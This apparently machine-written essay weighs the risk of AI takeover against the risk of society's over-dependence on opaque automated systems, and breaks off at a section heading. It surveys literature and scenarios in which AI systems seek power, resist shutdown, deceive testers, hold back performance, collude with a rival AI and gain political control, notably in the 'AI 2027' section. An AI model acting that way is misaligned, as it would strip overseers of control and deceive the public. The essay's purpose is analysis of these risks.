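# Machine takeover or human over-dependence: which is the more realistic danger from advanced machines

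## The two fears and what "more realistic" can mean

Machine takeover and over-dependence are the dangers people have most often seen in advanced machines. In a takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain decisive control over governments or other centres of power, against the will of the people living under them. In over-dependence, people rely on an automated system that nobody can fully explain or repair, and they keep no workable substitute for it. Both ideas are older than the electronic computer. Novelists and playwrights developed them first, scientists took them up after the Second World War, and by 2026 newspapers were contrasting them.

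In one possible takeover, a government lets AI systems run its communications, its payments and part of its armed forces. The systems pursue a goal of their own that a shutdown would interfere with, so they lock out the officials who could stop them, freeze the accounts of anyone who resists and send out orders in ministers' names. Soldiers and civil servants obey because the orders look genuine or because the machines control their pay. The country's people still know how to run it, but they no longer have the power to.

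Over-dependence can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose hospitals, banks and the tax office gradually move their work onto one automated system because it costs less and makes fewer mistakes than their staff did. The staff retire, and the firms that serviced the old equipment close. Then the system starts making errors in deciding who gets a pension or which patients get surgery, and no engineer can trace the cause. Ministers keep all their legal powers but can do very little with them, because nobody can repair the system and nothing else could do its work if they switched it off.

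### From Butler to Joy

*Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler printed in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people were giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power" every day, which would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. Machines would eventually keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and would mostly treat them kindly. He thought machines had no need to fight. They were gaining ground because more and more people spent their lives tending them, and they had a reason to look after people because they could not reproduce without human help. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun. Butler was at least half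 joking, but his letter expresses both the fear of machine takeover and the fear of dependence, and it treats dependence as proof that machines rule.

Nine years later, Butler proposed a different remedy in *Erewhon*, an 1872 satirical novel about a country that long ago destroyed most of its machines. A treatise by one of its citizens gives the reasons. The citizen concedes that people without any machines would die out in six weeks, which the letter had not mentioned. He therefore asks only for the destruction of the machines that people can spare, and he wants it soon because a later rebellion would cause even more suffering. Machines, in his phrase, "serve that they may rule". He is describing lock-in, a state in which leaving a system is so hard that people keep it even when they would rather leave. Both fears remain, but the treatise puts more emphasis on dependence than the letter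 did.

Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) depicts over-dependence without a takeover. Nearly everyone lives alone in an underground cell, where a worldwide Machine meets every need. People have forgotten that humans built it and have begun to treat it as a god. Each technician knows a part of the Machine and none knows the whole. HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (9)* (2015) reprints the pages on which the collapse begins. The apparatus that supplies beds fails, and complaints pass from one committee to the next. The inhabitants mistake the breakdown for a seizure of power. They think somebody is meddling with the Machine to make himself king, and they call for his punishment. The committee of the Mending Apparatus finally confesses that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Ferrara (2025), in *The machines never stop. On the slippery slope of artificial intelligence*, reads the story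 as Plato's myth of the cave in reverse, since its people return to the dark voluntarily.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", is the classic takeover story. A factory sells artificial workers, governments arm them as soldiers, and the robots organise and kill every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The play also involves dependence. Human births stop before the revolt, and one of the factory's scientists explains that robots have made people superfluous. After their victory, the robots discover that they depended on humans too, because everyone who knew the secret of making more robots is dead and the secret is lost.

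In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines have already taken over and almost nobody has noticed. Four giant computers, the Machines, plan the world's economy. Small errors turn up in their results, such as too much steel in one place and a canal behind schedule in another. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making these errors deliberately to ease a few of their opponents out of influence, because they have concluded that humanity would come to harm without machine guidance. No human can check that conclusion, because each generation of computers did the calculations for the next, through about ten steps, and the result is beyond any team of mathematicians. The story therefore belongs to both the takeover and the over-dependence traditions, although Calvin approves of the Machines' control.

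Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, brought the subject into the scientific press with "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960). Arthur Samuel's draughts program had by then learned to beat Samuel, so a machine outdoing its maker was no longer speculation. Wiener's main argument was that people may be able in principle to understand and criticise what a machine does, but if it acts faster than they can follow, their criticism comes after the damage. He therefore warned that whoever starts such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His fear is closer to takeover than to over-dependence, although people in the essay lose control because the machine carries out its instructions too quickly for anyone to take them back, not because it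 seeks power.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in 2000. The essay quotes a passage that had impressed Joy in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before he learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose mail bombs killed three people. Kaczynski argued that if people let machines make the decisions, society could drift into such dependence that switching them off would amount to suicide, even if nobody deliberately handed over power and the machines never seized it. If people kept control, a tiny elite would command the large systems. Joy rejected the crimes but took the reasoning seriously. He himself worried that robots, engineered organisms and very small machines could copy themselves beyond anyone's control. His essay therefore contains both fears, with dependence described in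 Kaczynski's words and loss of control in Joy's own.

### The argument in 2026

Two terms have entered the discussion since then. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions as well as answering. A chatbot asked for a cheap flight lists a few, while an agent compares them, fills in the passenger's details, pays, and tries another card if the first one fails. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users want. A misaligned system pursues something else, though not necessarily out of malice. For example, an agent told to reduce complaints might hide the complaint form. In the best-known example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI given the task of producing paperclips turns all available matter into them, including people. A professor retells it in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*

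Takeover by the machines themselves depends on misalignment, but over-dependence can develop even when machines do what their users want. Forster's Machine does so until it breaks, and better alignment would not have saved its users. Obedient systems also bring the danger of power concentration, in which the few people who command them gain outsized control, as Kaczynski's elite does. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that many researchers worry less about agents that decide to end humanity than about people or nations who use AI to wipe out their enemies.

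In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, writing that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent over ten years. That autumn Samuele Vinanzi, a senior lecturer in robotics and AI at Sheffield Hallam University in England, disagreed in the *Daily Mail*. He considers it unrealistic that AI would seize power grids or nuclear plants, and sees the real threat in "enfeeblement", the slow erosion of human abilities as people pass more and more tasks to machines. *ИИ может уничтожить человечество не так, как в «Терминаторе»*, published by the Ukrainian outlet TSN, gives a full account of his reasoning.

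Vinanzi objects that takeover stories overlook how far any action in the physical world still depends on people, materials and infrastructure. Even making a lethal virus requires trained laboratory staff. CNA's commentator similarly argues that intelligence is not power, since an AI trying to cover the planet with paperclip factories would run into planning rules, lawsuits and activists blocking the bulldozers. But his commentary also gives an example that weakens this argument. Stanford researchers used an AI model of genetic sequences to create 16 new viruses. They sent the sequences to a mail-order laboratory and got the viruses back in test tubes, for a couple of hundred thousand dollars at most. People did the physical work, as Vinanzi would expect, but they did it for a paying customer, and such a customer need not explain its aims.

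People can also choose to weaken this obstacle. According to the Los Angeles Times, the research institute RAND concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. RAND added that this could change if AI models became part of the decision chain or gained unauthorised access to it. Vinanzi's argument is therefore strong against a sudden seizure from outside, but weaker against one from inside systems that people have already handed over to AI. In TSN's report, Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, says he expects that deep integration into the economy would let a superhuman AI build up power across infrastructure, industry and the military, and warns that this might not happen gradually.

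Vinanzi argues that enfeeblement builds up through many small choices to let a machine write, program, research or decide. Psychologists call this habit cognitive offloading, the use of outside tools to save mental effort. The eventual result, in his account, is a population that struggles to think without AI and is less able to understand, check and overrule the systems it relies on. In his most dramatic example, he says US forces recently came close to boarding a Chinese-flagged ship because a chatbot had produced a false report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and they held back only because someone stopped to ask questions. This is evidence of misplaced trust but poor evidence of lost ability, since someone did check and the check worked.

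Enfeeblement is also narrower than over-dependence. A hospital whose surgeons have lost a skill is safe enough if the hospital next door has kept it. A country full of capable engineers can still depend on a system that none of them can open or replace. The historian Yuval Noah Harari emphasises understanding instead of skill. He told Czech Television that losing the ability to understand the systems that govern people's lives is a greater danger than killer robots, as the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports in *„Oamenii sunt vacile viitorului”, spune Yuval Harari. Ce înseamnă avertismentul celebrului istoric*. He compares people to cows, which can see humans but know nothing of money or the bond market, which determine what happens to them. AI could leave people just as unable to understand their own banks, courts and governments.

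Not everyone accepts that the two fears are rivals. The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, does not believe in the doomsday scenarios, but he thinks a superintelligent AI would have no need to enslave people who already serve it so willingly. He dismisses the precautions that researchers urged in 2023, including bans on AI writing code and controlling outside devices, as out of touch with what companies were already doing. His view of willing service resembles Butler's. Some researchers now study a related process called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step because machines replace them there, without any seizure of power.

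### Four measures of "realistic"

Vinanzi uses "more realistic" mainly to mean that people have already seen more of the harm. Over-dependence starts ahead on this measure because its early stages are ordinary events, such as people no longer practising a skill or checking a report, whereas no AI system has taken over a government. But the measure favours slow dangers over sudden ones, since a takeover that could happen only once would leave no earlier cases to count.

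Hubinger's figure instead estimates how likely the worst outcome is. There is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) acknowledges. Insiders share their "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability of catastrophe, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99 per cent or more. These guesses may not refer to the same event, since some people mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

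We therefore have to judge separately how bad each outcome would be. A takeover could mean a massacre, as in Čapek, or a comfortable life as the machines' domestic animals, as in Butler. Over-dependence could mean anything from a month of disruption at a pensions office to the death of nearly everybody, as in Forster's last pages. Comparing the worst case of one with the mildest case of the other doesn't show which danger is more serious.

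The remaining measure is how far people could reverse the harm. This depends largely on whether they have kept a fallback, a tested way of carrying on when an automated system fails or is off.

A power grid run by AI agents shows how the ranking can change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over twenty years there is a one-in-four chance that the software fails, the operators can no longer restart the grid by hand, and a winter blackout kills 2,000 people. Suppose also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agents become misaligned, use the grid to coerce the government, and cause 5 million deaths. Over-dependence ranks first on likelihood by a factor of 250, and takeover ranks first on severity by a factor of 2,500. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 500 expected deaths from the blackout and 5,000 from the takeover, so takeover is the larger danger. If the chance of takeover were one in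 20,000, its expected deaths would fall to 250, and over-dependence would be the larger danger. The order changes at one in 10,000, and nobody has the evidence to tell odds of that size apart.

The ranking can change again when we consider how reversible each danger is. Takeover usually looks harder to undo, because agents that had won control of the grid would resist any attempt to take it back, while engineers relearning a lost skill face no such resistance. But if the grid has trained staff and manual switches, an attempted seizure might be over in an afternoon. If the last people who understood the grid have retired and the manual switches have been scrapped, the country could need years to recover from an accidental fault.

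## The case that machines could take political control

The argument for takeover starts from machines built for ordinary jobs rather than conquest, such as the agents running the power grid in the example above. It assumes that such a machine has a goal that spans months or years, enough skill to plan for it, and an accurate picture of the people who could switch it off. People who make the argument think this gives the machine a reason to take power, almost whatever its goal is.

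### Why a capable machine would seek power

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its standard form. Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith analyzed the argument at length in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. A more intelligent version would lose more reliably, and learning what humans mean by "good" would not make it start winning.

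Bostrom also argued that very different goals call for the same means. For example, a system told to grow a pension fund over thirty years will do better if it is still running at the end, if nobody changes its goal, and if it gains more ability, better technology and more money, even though its instructions include none of these aims. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. They expect it to lead to power-seeking, which means gaining resources, influence or protection from shutdown because these help with almost any goal.

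A system could still be safe if its goals ruled out the kinds of power-seeking that people object to. Proponents of the argument therefore have to explain why the goals will be wrong, and they point to how developers train AI. To build a modern system, developers adjust a large network until its behaviour scores well. They then have to infer what it has learned to pursue, because they did not write its goals themselves.

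Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the starkest version of this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe AI systems as grown rather than crafted, and compare training with evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with sweeteners containing almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained machine's goals to diverge from its makers' intentions in the same way, once it has options it never had in training. They conclude that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide halt.

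Carlsmith agrees that the danger is real but is much less sure of the outcome. He separates misalignment from incompetence. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has failed at the right goal, whereas a misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company. He also thinks it may be enough for a system to behave well in the situations it will actually meet, which developers can partly control, rather than in every physically possible situation.

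A misaligned system that understands its own position is difficult to correct, because it has a reason to behave well while people can still retrain it or switch it off. Carlsmith thinks it might keep behaving well long after its release, until trying to take power seemed worth the risk. He contrasts this with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinkers of this school generally believe that activating a misaligned superintelligence would be irreversible, since the system would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its goals.

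Machines with faulty goals would not necessarily seek power. Carlsmith describes a system that plans cleverly to send all of a grid's electricity to the wrong one of two towns, but never considers seeking power for itself. Training might produce many systems like that, because developers will penalize any power-seeking they can see. He is also cautious about the popular analogy that more intelligent machines could control the fate of humans as humans control the fate of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did not design humans, whereas people do design AI.

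### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the premises above it are true. The last column below, calculated from his figures, shows what the overall probability would be if that row's premise were certain and the other figures stayed the same.

| Premise | His probability | Running product | Total if this premise were certain |
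|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, make plans, and understand how power works | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Building ones that will not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
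| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The total is a product, so halving the probability of any premise halves the total. The two premises at 40 per cent could rise the most. Carlsmith gave the difficulty of building safe systems only 40 per cent because he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems, unless a system deceives its testers. He gave the spread to all of humanity the same figure because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the end of human control.

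Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has made the top row certain should raise the total only to 7.9 per cent. On Carlsmith's figures, then, the main questions are whether developers can build systems that behave well after release and whether societies would stop a failure before it spread, rather than how fast AI progresses. A reader who put the chance of such a spread at 5 per cent and kept Carlsmith's other figures would get a total of about 0.6 per cent.

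In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Raising both of the 40 per cent premises to 60 per cent would be enough, giving a total of 11.6 per cent. He claimed little precision. His own low and high inputs gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. However, he left out catastrophes that do not involve power-seeking, such as AI that empowers the wrong people.

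The 5 per cent also refers to much more than the capture of a state. If AI systems ruled one country for a year against its people's will, that would be a takeover, but it would not permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. Such a case might fall between the 13.5 per cent in Carlsmith's fourth row and the 5.4 per cent in his fifth.

### The political route in "AI 2027"

Carlsmith lists many ways a system might gain power, from hacking to manipulating politics. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) arranges some of them into a story with dates. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues tried out possible scenarios in about 25 tabletop exercises.

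In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain trains a system named Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but except on subjects with checkable answers, it cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest. Agent-4 comes to treat honesty as a nuisance, much as some chief executives treat regulation. Safety researchers then notice that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the system had been holding back. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A committee of managers and officials votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4.

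In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-5 gains political influence by giving good advice. By December 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to it, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. It slants its advice and arranges small favours between politicians. It could perhaps stage a coup, but people might still unplug it, so it works through existing institutions. Its persuasion is ordinary lobbying, and *AI 2027* claims that events would run the same way if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

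Agent-5 then gains economic influence. During 2028 it manages job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced, while growth and tax revenue soar. It tells the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the generals overcome their reluctance to remove humans from the decision-making chain. China's own AI makes the same case in Beijing, and the two systems secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Both countries set up special zones where AI plans production, and by the end of the year these zones produce a million robots a month. In this ending, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

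The story shows how a takeover could happen without a visible battle, but it cannot show that one is likely. Every added detail makes a story less probable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed. The takeover also depends on people at each stage. If the committee had voted to stop, Agent-4 could not have built its successor, and the story has a second ending from the same point in which humans stay in control.

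The authors have revised their dates several times, both earlier and later. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AI that matches human experts across the board, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. In January 2026 several newspapers reported a long delay in the forecast. The authors' reply, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, explains that reporters had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it.

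In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It also published a simple method for estimating when an automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already doubles programmers' speed, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. The starting figure is uncertain. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold speed-up in an internal survey, while the research group METR measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times in a study, though it thinks that estimate is too low.

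Some of the scenario's political predictions have been less accurate than its technical ones. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened, and its largest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. Its authors' forecasts now also assume that AI advances as fast as the technology allows, with no government slowing it down. The part about political control begins in late 2027, so it has not yet been tested.

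### What people would lose

"Taking control" can mean several things, and the evidence needed differs for each. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, assumes that AI systems do acquire great power and asks what would then happen to people. Adam Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, distinguishes three outcomes:

- **Domination** means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs a willing team for its own good does not dominate it, but a ruler who can ignore the interests of the ruled does.
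- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the ability to build a good life, for instance to get food and shelter, form friendships or do things they find meaningful.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Even a world under a single human dictator would not meet this definition, because a human would still be deciding.

People can lose political control without being incapacitated, and the two can occur separately. In *AI 2027*, Americans in mid-2028 are richer than ever, so they are not incapacitated, yet they have almost no say in what comes next. Butler's well-kept human pets would be in a similar position.

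AI systems can also dominate people just by having the power to control them, even if they never use it. Bales considers it relatively clear that capable AI systems could plausibly have this power if people handed them the armed forces and the economy. More radical forms of disempowerment are harder to establish. He finds that they require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

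This finding weakens the inference from "AI systems will be powerful" to "humans will have no influence left". It is much weaker evidence against a takeover of one government, which would require power over its ministries, money and soldiers but not over everyone everywhere. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which AI far below superintelligence can disrupt. This kind of loss may be serious without being a takeover.

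### The objection that adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think it is a mistake to see AI as a potential rival. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI with electricity. An invention changes society only after people build products on it and reorganise their work around them, which usually takes decades. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them.

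They also expect people to stay in control throughout, since nobody will give a system an important job before it has done well at less important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them or ignores traffic laws, its owner will shut it down and its makers will redesign it long before anyone lets such a machine run a factory. Companies can also limit a system's access, monitor it and install automatic cut-outs, as engineers do with other hazardous equipment.

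*Grounded Scaling* (2026) disputes the pace that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. It accepts that institutions hold adoption back but predicts a sudden acceleration once AI agents work in settings where software can reliably check their results. Smooth improvement with no such jump, it says, would favour Narayanan and Kapoor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds existing evidence on both sides. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and advanced AI might solve the practical problems that delay its own adoption. Yet the review found no effect on the economy as a whole, which could mean that adoption is slow or that firms are still reorganising before the gains appear.

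The figure of 100 million users may be a poor measure of the risk of political control, because most of those users have given a chatbot no authority over anything. *AI 2027* describes a route that would require only a few hundred senior people to trust the same adviser, rather than mass adoption, and a cabinet can take up a new adviser much faster than an industry can rebuild its factories.

The other reply, about the paperclip robot, is that gradual promotion catches machines that are clumsy or openly disobedient, but would not catch one that behaves well at every stage in order to gain more responsibility. Carlsmith's optimism about testing likewise depends on AI systems not deceiving people successfully. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI systems would hide their goals, which researchers can investigate with behavioural tests.

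### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask people who dismiss the danger to explain how humanity would survive. They reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways one of these premises could be false, and raise difficulties for each.

In the technical-plateau story, the science proves too hard, and many sceptics believe something close to this. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, lists ten speakers who see no credible near-term path to superintelligence, but only two who rely on physical and infrastructural limits, the kind of obstacle Vinanzi stresses. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI can help to improve AI, and that it may not need to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Millions of roughly human-level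 systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could be dangerous enough.

In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Some 68,000 people signed a call in late 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), which also argues that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology and may drive it underground or abroad. Companies and countries are in a race, so if one stops, the others can carry on. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident might change this, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the age of airships. They conclude that a safety device that saves a city from AI in 2030 might also prevent the shock that would have led to a ban, leaving everyone exposed to a stronger system in 2040.

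The remaining stories allow AI to become extremely powerful. In one, its goals give it no reason to destroy people. Indifference to humanity would be enough, but even an indifferent machine might compete with people for energy and materials or resist their attempts to control it. And if a harmless machine flew off into space, companies would go back to work on one they could use. In the other story, people detect dangerous systems and disable them, but small risks add up. If oversight had a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 4 per cent over 44 years and 63 per cent over a thousand.

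Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. At 90 per cent each it falls to one in 10,000, and at 10 per cent each it rises to about 66 per cent. They conclude that anyone who wants to dismiss the danger must be very confident in at least some of the stories.

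The method is a good way to test a sceptic's reasoning but a poor way to measure the risk. Someone with no idea, who answers "fifty-fifty" at every step, gets 6.25 per cent from these four layers and 1.6 per cent from Carlsmith's six premises, because Carlsmith divided the question into more parts. Carlsmith also stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead.

Their definition of survival matters even more for the question of political control. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of meaningful choice over one's own life as failures to survive, but not the loss of political control alone. Their estimates of doom therefore exclude a takeover like the one in one of their survival stories, where AI systems take over world government but otherwise leave people to flourish.

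## The case that societies will depend on machines they cannot understand or replace

The argument for over-dependence is that societies come to rely too heavily on machines through a series of sensible decisions, each of which makes the next one easier. It does not require an AI system that seeks power.

A hypothetical water company lets an AI system set the dose of chlorine. The system does this better than the staff, so after a year or two they stop checking its doses against their own calculations. The company doesn't replace operators who retire, because new ones would have little to do. After fifteen years nobody remembers why the dose has to rise after heavy rain, or which of the old manuals still match the pipes. A contractor removes the hand-operated valves, which cost money to maintain and which nobody has touched for a decade. The directors can still order the system off at any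 time, but they would need a year to train people who could supply the city's water without it, and the city needs water every day.

None of this does any harm until the software fails, its doses gradually become wrong because the river has changed, or the city needs a different policy and nobody knows how to put it into the system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the final stage, in which an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical access to switch a system off, yet find it harder and harder to do so because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, since independent fallbacks, tested procedures and staff who keep their expertise all make a shutdown easier.

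The water company could have broken the chain at little cost in its early years by keeping the valves and running the works by hand one day a month. Anyone who fears over-dependence must therefore explain why organisations would not take such precautions. The explanations come from psychology, computer science, political theory and sociology, and most are at least forty years old.

### Why supervision gets harder

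Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied people who watch over automated industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers often see human operators as unreliable but still leave them the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. These tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both.

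Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make the output swing around the target. An expert who has spent years only watching an automated plant may have become a beginner again. The plant will also probably be behaving abnormally when the expert has to step in, so the job will demand more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in a sudden emergency.

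Watching the machine is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Managers can make them write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic controls may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too big to correct.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor for the task, it is also a poor way to decide which results to accept.

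She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If so, a good safety record in the first years of automation is little evidence of how safe the next thirty will be. The water company's first supervisors had learned about chlorine by dosing it themselves, but their successors would know it only from the screen readings.

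Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator, although a simulator can only include faults that someone has thought of. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on training. This spending is hard to justify because the training will look like waste for years. Workers also sometimes resist automation. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching the process to manual.

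Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited these problems three decades later in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields to identify where they persisted.

### Programs that nobody understands

Bainbridge's operators could at least hope to telephone the engineer who designed their system. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that many large programs had no such person to consult. He had become famous in the 1960s for Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist so well that many users believed it had empathy. Their reaction alarmed him, and he became one of his field's best-known critics.

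In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) contrasted programs that rest on an explicit theory with programs that do not. Unless Mathlab, a program for doing mathematics, had a programming error, users who disagreed with its answer were disagreeing with mathematics that they could look up. But governments and armed forces, he wrote, also relied on huge patchworks of code that teams had extended for years until they worked, such as the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. By the time such a program came into use, most of its programmers had left, and no individual or small team understood how it worked.

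Weizenbaum concluded that officials were making decisions by rules that nobody explicitly knew and that they could not change, because any large change was likely to break the whole program. He pointed to the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked but nobody could substantially alter or abandon because too many people had come to depend on them. He also thought that responsibility disappeared. When a decision comes from a program with no real author, citizens have no reasons to argue with, as they would if an official had made it.

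Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* applied the argument to whole institutions. In a passage quoted in Carr's *Eliza's World* (2008), he wrote that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so entangled with a structure that removing it would fatally damage the structure. He admitted that this was virtually a tautology, but he also made a more informative historical claim. He argued that American society after the war could have survived without computers, but government, business and industry adopted them so eagerly that society in its new form could not. In the book's preface, reprinted in *Computers and People* (1976), he argued that people should not give some tasks to computers, even if computers can do them.

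The political theorist Langdon Winner developed a similar argument in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), though he did not mean that machines had aims of their own. He asked "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?", as quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*. He wanted to know whether the requirements of large technical systems determine how a society runs, regardless of who holds office. A new board at the water company, for instance, would face the same missing valves as the old one.

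Winner thought the connections between the parts of a technological society had become too complex for anyone to understand. People therefore have to take it on faith that the parts usually work and that other specialists know what they are doing. He also described "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as people adjusting their ends to suit the technical means they have. For example, a school might gradually stop setting essays because its software marks only short answers. Dependence then becomes hard to notice, because people no longer want what the system cannot provide.

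In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), Ronni Rosenberg, a student of Weizenbaum's, pointed out that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline reservation system can be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. So the fact that millions of people use a system with ease is no evidence that anyone could repair it. Rosenberg also linked incomprehensibility to trust, since users who cannot follow how a system reached its output must either do the work themselves or accept the output uncritically.

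### A thousand offices and one system

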